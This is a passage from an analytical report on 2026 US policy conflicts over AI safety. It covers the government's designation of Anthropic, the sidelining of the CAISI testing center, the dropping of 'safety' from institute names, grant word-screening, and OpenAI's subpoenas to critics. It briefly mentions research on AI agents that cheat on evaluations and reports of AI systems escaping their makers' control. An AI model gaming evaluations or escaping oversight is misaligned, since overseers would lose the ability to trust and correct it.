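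| Designation under the 2018 law | 3 March | Upheld in September; still in force on 20 November, after more than eight months |
| Military use of Claude | Phase-out from March | Ended by early October, with no reversal |
| Mythos and Fable offline | June | Restored by agreement the same month |

The longest-lasting losses are therefore in military work, where judges defer most to the government. These losses could still affect Anthropic's other sales. After the September ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome told contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude in both military and civilian work might find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to keep the two kinds of work separate.

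Anthropic still grew, and by November it was worth more than $1.5 trillion. The government cited news of its rising revenue as evidence that the designation hadn't damaged its reputation. Lin replied that growth while her order was in effect revealed little about what would have happened without it. She was right, but the growth does suggest that any damage remaining after her order was small relative to the company's size.

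The dispute also won Anthropic customers and allies. Soon after Trump's order, Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store, with record sign-ups. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company, as did 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. So did TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had both resisted SB 53. CCIA was also defending its members' interests. It warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling left contractors less certain about what could make them a supply-chain risk.

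That uncertainty could discourage other AI companies from setting limits on military use or criticizing the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about dangerous uses of AI. These statements are evidence of fear, but not that any company abandoned a limit it would otherwise have kept, and the 38 employees were still willing to speak.

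### Why the government punished Anthropic

The simplest explanation for the designation is that Anthropic refused the contract terms. The department had accepted the restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth's ultimatum was about removing them. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit also identified the refusal as the impetus for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). If Anthropic had accepted by the deadline, Hegseth would probably not have designated it. The government's lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, but that is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's offer to drop the matter if Anthropic signed.

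But the refusal doesn't explain the scale of the response. Customers who dislike a seller's terms normally buy from somebody else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Losing military sales was an ordinary consequence of failing to agree, but the government also barred Anthropic from civilian agencies and from private business with military contractors.

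Public criticism and politics explain this excess better. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's behavior in the press as a reason for distrust, Trump attacked the company as left-wing, and Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The timing is weaker evidence than these remarks. Lin also gave weight to the fact that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had set that date before the statement.

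There is much less evidence that Anthropic's support for regulation caused the punishment. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned it in his announcement, and Michael's stated reasons concerned the contract, the press and military operations. After Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025, the department kept negotiating with the company through the winter. Amodei did list support for regulation as a reason in an internal memo of 27 February, along with not supporting Trump and keeping to the company's limits. He had direct experience of the dispute, but he was also explaining a serious setback to his staff.

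Other companies' experience suggests that supporting AI safety rules was not enough to get a company punished. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. OpenAI still struck a new deal with the Defense Department after Anthropic's exclusion, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic offered only qualified approval. In January 2026 Hegseth announced that the military would use xAI's model Grok.

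These comparisons can't separate the effect of the contract terms from the effect of politics. Hegseth said that the other vendors hadn't raised Anthropic's objections, and Musk had spent heavily to help elect Trump. A better test would be a company that refused the terms while supporting Trump, or one that accepted them while criticizing him, but neither has come to light.

Poor personal relations explain the events of June better than those of February. Lin described the private contract negotiations as consistently respectful, but Axios's sources blamed the June shutdown largely on Anthropic's inability to communicate with the administration. That complaint was partly political, because officials objected that the company had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat".

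The refusal probably triggered the dispute, while the company's public criticism and perceived politics made the government's response harsher. If backlash is defined more narrowly as coercive power, the attempted boycott clearly qualifies, but the department's choice of another supplier does not. The boycott punished a company for publicly defending safety limits, so it counts as a cost of backlash against AI safety even if support for legislation had little to do with it.

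OpenAI may soon provide a better test of whether advocacy alone is risky. In September 2026 both Altman and Amodei warned loudly about AI, and Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, as Forlini reports. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. No federal penalty against OpenAI was publicly known by 5 December, but five days is too little time to learn much, since the February measures against Anthropic came more than four months after Sacks's attack.

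## The US AI testing center's loss of directors and public reports

Anthropic's dispute with the government also affected CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors, and the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. Most explanations of these events come from unnamed officials. Some of them had a stake in the events, because the Commerce Department and national security officials were fighting over who should test AI.

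### What the center does

CAISI is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. AI companies volunteer their most capable models for testing, often before release. They frequently provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that the tests show what a model could do if misused, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But neither the companies nor other agencies are required to act on the results, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

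Early in 2026 the center also released draft practices for running automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. It has also discussed automated benchmarking with an international network (NIST, 2026).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what the public gains from a published report. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tried the model on a programming test it had never published, so no developer could have trained on the answers. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. A business choosing between the two would have had trouble discovering this difference itself.

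### Two accounts of Burns's removal

Collin Burns started as the center's director on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. Unnamed Washington Post sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said the White House had forced him out over his time at Anthropic. In the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, Mitchell reported that the Commerce Department had chosen someone else during Burns's onboarding. A department spokesman quoted in that story praised the new choice, Chris Fall, but an unnamed official explained dropping Burns only by saying that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

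These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In his first week, Burns could have been at work and still going through onboarding, and the Commerce Department could have made the formal decision after the White House demanded it. According to a note under Mitchell's story, an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI, which fits the Post's account that he had already started. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) still repeated the onboarding version in July. The main difference is that the Post's sources gave a reason and the Commerce official didn't.

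Burns seems to have lost the job because of the quarrel with Anthropic, as the Post reported, and not because the White House wanted AI safety researchers out of the government. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models, still headed AI safety at CAISI in July, according to Transformer. His career has been at least as closely tied to AI safety as Burns's, so that background alone evidently didn't disqualify people from working there. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and nobody is known to have objected to that. The comparison with Christiano is imperfect, because a new director attracts more attention than an established staff member.

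The department named Fall the same day, so Burns's removal didn't leave a vacancy, but the center lost a director who had worked at two of the companies whose models it tests. Fall was an experienced manager of government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

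### The deleted announcement

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said its older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government was thus still arranging to test Anthropic's models less than two weeks after dropping a director who had worked at the company.

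The announcement was gone from the website by 11 May. Its link first led to an error message and later to the center's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reports that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, and that the three companies made no public statement.

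There is no sign that the deletion ended the agreements. NIST's description of the center, updated since the latest renaming, still refers to leading companies that volunteer their most capable models for testing before release. The deletion of the announcement is a minor loss to the public unless it was part of a wider move toward secrecy.

It may have been, because officials were fighting over AI testing at the time. In May, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported that a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models had set Commerce officials against national security aides. One source called the conflict a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a third side, officials who favored the AI industry, and reported that Trump had scrapped an executive order at the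 last minute. National security aides might have objected to an announcement that presented the Commerce Department as the government's main AI tester. That would explain the timing, but no official has confirmed it.

### The order to stop publishing

In a revised executive order signed on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

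A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said on the record only that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government.

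The Journal connected the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, since criminals could also use a report on which model is best at breaking into computers. It is also nearly the opposite of backlash against AI safety, because it comes from taking the danger seriously. Rivalry probably contributed too, since some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources.

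On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the pause. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but thought it should work together with CAISI. He argued for publishing largely because of competition with China. He wrote that CAISI's reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and so helped American businesses avoid them.

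### What the center went on publishing

The center was publishing again soon after the order. Its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but mentions Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the final version must have come out after the date on its cover. On 23 July, just over six weeks after the Journal's story, the center and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's list of the center's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, advice on handling incidents while training and testing AI, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

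The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported, in a story carried by ABC News in November, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The Journal had described a pause in one kind of report, and other people broadened the claim as they repeated it.

The July reports even covered cyberattacks, the subject that was supposed to need secrecy. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The GLM-5.2 report also gave scores for American models. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

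The public may still lack full reports on American models, especially results from before the models' release. The recent assessments on NIST's list are of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro from before the June order. It's hard to tell how much the order changed, because nobody outside the government knows which reports the center would have published without it.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained in a 13 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI no longer reported on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, since it has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards but none on censorship. Opposition to AI safety is probably not the cause, because Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the center to study whether Chinese models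 repeated the Communist Party's talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate".

Khanna also asked the department to justify Burns's removal, the deleted web page and the restrictions on publishing, and gave it until 1 September to answer. In November the White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. The July reports gave Budd at least part of what he had asked for, though his letter may not have prompted them.

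### Fall's resignation and the move toward the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure and made NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, acting head of CAISI. It gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. In Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but in April the department had called him "the next Director" and said nothing publicly about a short term.

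Khanna's letter says the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. It offers no evidence that Fall was ousted, and on an earlier page Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned. Fall's departure is a loss for the center, but it can't count as a cost of backlash because the reason for it isn't known.

The department expected to announce a new director within weeks. On 8 November, almost 16 weeks later, Raman was still doing the job alongside his main one.

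By then the White House was taking more direct control. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes the report and adds that Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. One of The Information's two unnamed sources, a White House official, blamed "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department. The other, a senior Commerce official, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

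If the Commerce official was right, Cairncross was already one of CAISI's managers, as well as a rival, when he ordered it in June to stop publishing. But the official had a reason to portray the White House's growing control as Lutnick's idea.

In November, the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials didn't want their names published because they feared repercussions for current staff. Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the center might gain prominence and money from being closer to the president.

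### Rivalry and backlash

The White House did not let the center's testing agreements lapse or cut its budget, which would have been the easiest way to stop testing AI for safety. The number of major developers with agreements grew from two to five. The center also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Added to its annual $10 million, the loan gave it about $15 million for 2026. In July, Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also finances AI safety work, described the center as "sidelined" but not under threat.

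CAISI's lack of influence was clearest during the June dispute over Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. It seems to have tested the technology days before the government imposed export controls, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. More depended on whom the president listened to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had received Amazon's complaint, doesn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A technical office with no legal authority would have struggled to influence such a decision even if nobody had campaigned against AI safety.

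Congress's failure to provide more money has other explanations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would authorize $100 million for CAISI, but most Democrats thought its provision overriding state laws was too broad. Some members then tried to add money to a smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million.

Backlash still probably made the center easier to sideline. It began under Biden as a safety institute, and the new administration had already spent a year distancing itself from that purpose when the intelligence agencies began competing for the work. With more support in the White House, the center might have kept its first choice of director and more of its role. This is a guess, and little in the documents or named officials' statements can test it. Burns's removal is the only one of the year's losses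 with direct testimony of a hostile motive, and that testimony is anonymous.

### What a new director could repair

A new director could restore the deleted announcement in an afternoon. Publishing freely would take longer, because the order to stop reportedly came from the White House, and a director who ignored it might not stay in the job any longer than Burns did.

Some gaps in the public record can still be filled. Anyone can keep a copy of GLM-5.2, so CAISI could run the missing censorship tests next year and get much the same results. American companies usually keep their models on their own computers and eventually retire them, so to run a missed test on a retired model, CAISI would need the company to supply it again, perhaps with its safeguards removed. If CAISI has unpublished results, it could release them later, but the businesses that needed them would already have chosen a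 model.

Recruitment could take years to recover. The center depends on people who know how companies build advanced models, many of whom work for those companies. Anthropic researchers considering applying now know that Burns may have lost the directorship because of a job at Anthropic. Researchers elsewhere can see that two directors left within three months. The Associated Press mentions other departures but doesn't count them or give reasons, and there are no public figures on applications, so the size of this loss is unknown. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's duties into law, which might reassure candidates that the office will survive but would do less to reassure them about their own jobs.

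The companies' trust matters even more, because they can stop volunteering models at any time. None is known to have done so, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI only days before the Journal reported the pause. Less encouragingly, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That could be because the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and a far larger budget.

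Moving the center's officials into the White House makes their testing harder to trust. A company that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed must trust that the government won't use the results against it in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to doubt this. The public worries instead that officials will go easy on companies they like. A respected director at the Commerce Department could do little about either problem while the center's senior staff answered to the president's advisers.

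## The removal of the word "safety" from institutes and research grants

The testing center that lost two directors in 2026 had been renamed in 2025 to remove the word "safety". Other governments and organizers also dropped the word, at different times and not all for the same reason.

| Body or event | Name with "safety" | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| US testing center | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by October 2026) |
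| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| US research consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium (May 2026) |
| Network of government institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science (by early 2026) |
| International summits | AI Safety Summit (Britain, 2023) | AI Seoul Summit (2024); AI Action Summit (Paris, 2025); AI Impact Summit (New Delhi, 2026) |

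The summits changed first. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul meeting in May 2024 and put innovation and inclusion on the agenda beside safety. This was eight months before Trump returned to office, so his administration could not have caused the change. Some officials still used the word "safety" for the meeting, and a later ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website calls it the "Seoul AI Safety Summit".

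### The two American renamings

In late May 2025 the Trump administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. Less than a week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

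Backlash is the most likely reason the word "safety" was removed. In February, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A new administration might have renamed a Biden office anyway, but this one already had a name available that included "safety" and chose one without it.

The second renaming came instead from Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By then the center's name no longer included "safety". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The White House said the new term better captured what the technology could do.

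This order may have deprived AI safety advocates of a useful word. They use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order applies the term to everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. Around the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the administration's definition, that would mean banning all of these systems.

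The new vocabulary hasn't spread far, however. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Giella found that federal agencies had mostly complied but still mixed the two terms. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

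### Whether the American work changed

The center's current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, limits its evaluations of national security risks to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also commits the center to guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty fits poorly with evaluating risks, since an honest evaluation might support the foreign regulation.

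The word "demonstrable" could exclude the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because that is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The center has still done some work on the subject. Its researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and in 2026 it published advice on handling incidents during training.

A chemistry project is the best example of how the office's work could continue under three names. In February 2025, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute, it announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The partners released their first benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesize a protein. Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models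 usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. A Scale executive quoted in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) said that the government had chosen the subject.

The budget didn't change much either. Congress allowed the new institute up to $10 million for 2024, and ABC News reports that its annual budget is still $10 million.

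NIST founded the research consortium in 2023 with more than 280 organizations, to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, which dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them instead to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April, Trump's directive against such bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

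NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and said that it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency promised that much of the earlier work would continue and said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that they had slowed or stopped. One restarted group works on chemical and biological security. Another still has "Bias Effects" in its name, although NIST describes the group's subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.

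The new agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to one approved passage, which mentions "secure" AI but not safe AI. Members who want to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance. An agency has a good reason to control how companies advertise their links to it, and the approved passage includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse anyone's products. But a rule that covers opinion articles could also discourage members from criticizing government policy, which would matter more than the missing word.

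### Britain's change to "security"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Fortune (2025) noted that the two men sounded similar. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

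Kyle was probably not just copying Vance, because he announced a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office at the same time, and two government departments seldom arrange that in three days. He might have been anticipating what the new US administration wanted, since the election result had been known since November. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and if so, the new name was partly a more accurate description.

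Kyle promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The same announcement said that a new team would research crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He said his department would deal with bias through other programs, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. Kyle (2025) also wrote that the institute could not ignore possible harm from AI models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. "Security" therefore did not exclude loss of control, the danger that most worries many AI safety researchers. In 2026 the AI Security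 Institute, which had by then moved to the Cabinet Office, still described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

### The case for "security" and the case against

Supporters of the word "security" can argue that politicians who distrust AI safety will still pay for protection against hackers and chemical weapons. Trump's executive order published in June made it US policy to promote "AI innovation and security" (Federal Register, 2026). The same month, the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to put the testing center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Both fit the argument, but neither shows that the word made the difference, because AI models had become much better at cyberattacks by then, which could have won the center support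 under any name.

The objection is that "security" implies an enemy, and much of the harm from AI doesn't involve one. Hospital software can recommend worse care for one group of patients without anyone attacking it. If an institute can work only on threats to the nation, someone else has to find faults like this. Britain at least named the programs that would look for them.

In the United States, a separate campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs probably contributed more to the loss of research on bias than the removal of the word "safety" did. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from NIST's main guide to managing AI risk. It also directed the renamed center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. Officials with those priorities would have cut research on bias even if the institute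 had kept "safety" in its name.

### Word lists in research grants

The same campaign reached research grants. In February 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, was checking tens of thousands of grants against a list of hundreds of DEI-related terms. Two NSF officials described the process anonymously to the broadcaster NPR (Michigan Public, 2025). One researcher's proposal contained two of the listed words, "diverse" and "underrepresented". Such a list put AI research on discrimination at greater risk than research on runaway agents.

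*Science under Threat?* (2026) measured how economists responded by comparing those at universities that depend heavily on federal money with those at universities that depend on it less. This comparison helps to separate fear for funding from changes in academic fashion. Economists at the more dependent universities reduced their use of the flagged words in sensitive contexts. Their use of the words across all contexts showed no such drop, as one would expect if they were avoiding the subjects under scrutiny rather than the words themselves. Estimates from the full text of papers also suggested a drop among the papers that used the words most, but most of the full-text estimates were imprecise, so it is less certain that the research itself changed.

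In March 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, required researchers to remove "DEI language" from awards that didn't support DEI activities. A court struck down the underlying directives in June, and the Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place in August. But in December NIH introduced software that screens the text of applications, reportedly for at least 235 terms. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in a 2026 class action say the software was built from words that appeared often in the grants terminated in 2025. If they are right, NIH was still screening for the vocabulary of the canceled grants after the courts had rejected the original directives.

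### What health researchers did after 2003

The best evidence on whether research changes when its wording does comes from an earlier dispute. In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior, and lost by two votes. That October a congressional employee accidentally sent NIH a much longer list, naming 157 researchers and more than 250 grants. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all in January 2004 and canceled none.

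For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and then sent a survey to all 162. By October 2006, 82 had answered.

| Reported response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts of later applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
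| Made a major career change | 5% (four people) |

The deleted words included "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One researcher wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most of those who changed their wording thought the change made no difference to the science, and some NIH staff had recommended it. But about a quarter of the respondents changed or abandoned research. One switched from studying single people and sexual minorities to studying married heterosexual couples.

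Kempner warned that the study couldn't prove the controversy caused these changes. It had no comparison group, and researchers were recalling decisions from two or three years before. The people who responded may have differed from those who didn't. Three people declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while others were eager to speak out. Even if none of the people who didn't respond had changed anything, about 26% of the full group would have removed words and 12% would have altered or dropped research. Those are large effects for an attack in which nobody lost a grant, and they were still present more than two years after NIH settled the matter.

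The attack also strengthened some people's resolve. About 10% of respondents felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some of those who felt pride still censored their applications.

### "Climate change" in grant summaries

The record of how often a contested term appears is longer for climate research, but its figures come from two separate counts that may have used different methods.

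| Year | NSF grants mentioning "climate change" | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 783 | NPR |
| 2016 | 520 | NPR |
| 2017 | About 310 | Calculated from NPR's reported 40% fall |
| 2023 | 889 | Grist |
| 2025 | 148 | Grist |

In 2017 NPR interpreted the fall as partly self-censorship, because "extreme weather" and "environmental change" had become slightly more common. GBH's *Climate scientists watch their words, hoping to stave off funding cuts* (2017) reports that four climate researchers admitted anonymously that they had removed the phrase from proposals or summaries, or had advised students who had done so. Nobody interviewed had seen evidence of political orders to NSF.

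The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, replied that NPR's data showed an equally large fall between 2010 and 2012, under Barack Obama, and that the alternative terms had become rarer too. The earlier fall is a serious objection because it shows that the count can drop sharply without a hostile White House. The timing is also a problem. Michael Dietze, an ecologist at Boston University, told The Daily Free Press that many of the 2017 grants came from proposals written before the election. Self-censorship could still have affected those grants, because after approving a project, NSF staff sometimes encouraged scientists to reword its public summary.

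The phrase apparently became more common again, since Grist, a nonprofit news organization that covers climate change, found more grants mentioning it in 2023 than NPR had found in 2009. By 2025 the number had fallen by 83%, although Grist's article gives the figure as 77%. "Extreme weather" became more common again, which suggests that changed wording explains part of the fall, but NSF also approved fewer climate grants in Trump's second term, and Eos reported that reviews had slowed its awards considerably.

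Not everyone went back to "climate change" between Trump's two terms. Austin Becker, who studies ports and storms at the University of Rhode Island, began writing "coastal resilience" during the first term and "just stuck with that ever since", as quoted in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026). His motive for the research stayed the same, but anyone searching grants for "climate change" would miss his work.

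New labels also carry risks. An anonymous scientist at the Agriculture Department said the department had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars for research on growing plants without soil. The project had little to do with the climate, but officials had labeled it climate research to please the Biden administration, and the next administration canceled projects with that label. AI researchers who now describe their work as "security" or "innovation" could lose funding in the same way under a president who dislikes those words.

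Given these precedents, any fall in the number of NSF awards that mention "AI safety" could mean that researchers have dropped the subject or that they have only renamed it. A keyword search cannot distinguish the two, so someone would have to read the projects or ask the researchers, as Kempner did.

### Where "safety" has reappeared

Many people outside government never stopped using the word "safety". In November 2026, 17 months after Lutnick renamed the office, the Associated Press still called it "the US center for AI safety" in a headline. Trump also became a little more cautious. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. On 4 December he said of superintelligence that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

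The clearest official return of the word "safety" was in France, whose 2025 summit had "action" in its title. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines.

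## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Companies can also make AI safety advocacy expensive by using subpoenas in a lawsuit. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company's lawyers demanded internal documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One of them, Encode, had three full-time employees and had worked on California's SB 53, which legislators were still debating.

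### Why a subpoena is expensive to answer

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for testimony or documents. In American federal lawsuits, each side's lawyers can send one to people outside the case without asking a judge first.

Anyone who ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt. A recipient who thinks the demand is excessive can object in writing, and the other side must then ask a judge to enforce it. The recipient can also ask a judge to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026), from an unrelated case, says that judges have discretion over both kinds of request and can suspend the duty to comply while they decide.

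Complying with a subpoena and fighting it both cost money, even for a group that has nothing to hand over. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that the searches OpenAI wanted would be "quite expensive" and that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost just as much (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

The legal bill for answering a subpoena depends on how much material the other side requests, not on what the recipient can afford. The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston, had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Even a modest legal bill of $15,000 would have consumed more than a fifth of that. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that could value it at $500 billion.

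### Who was served and what OpenAI wanted

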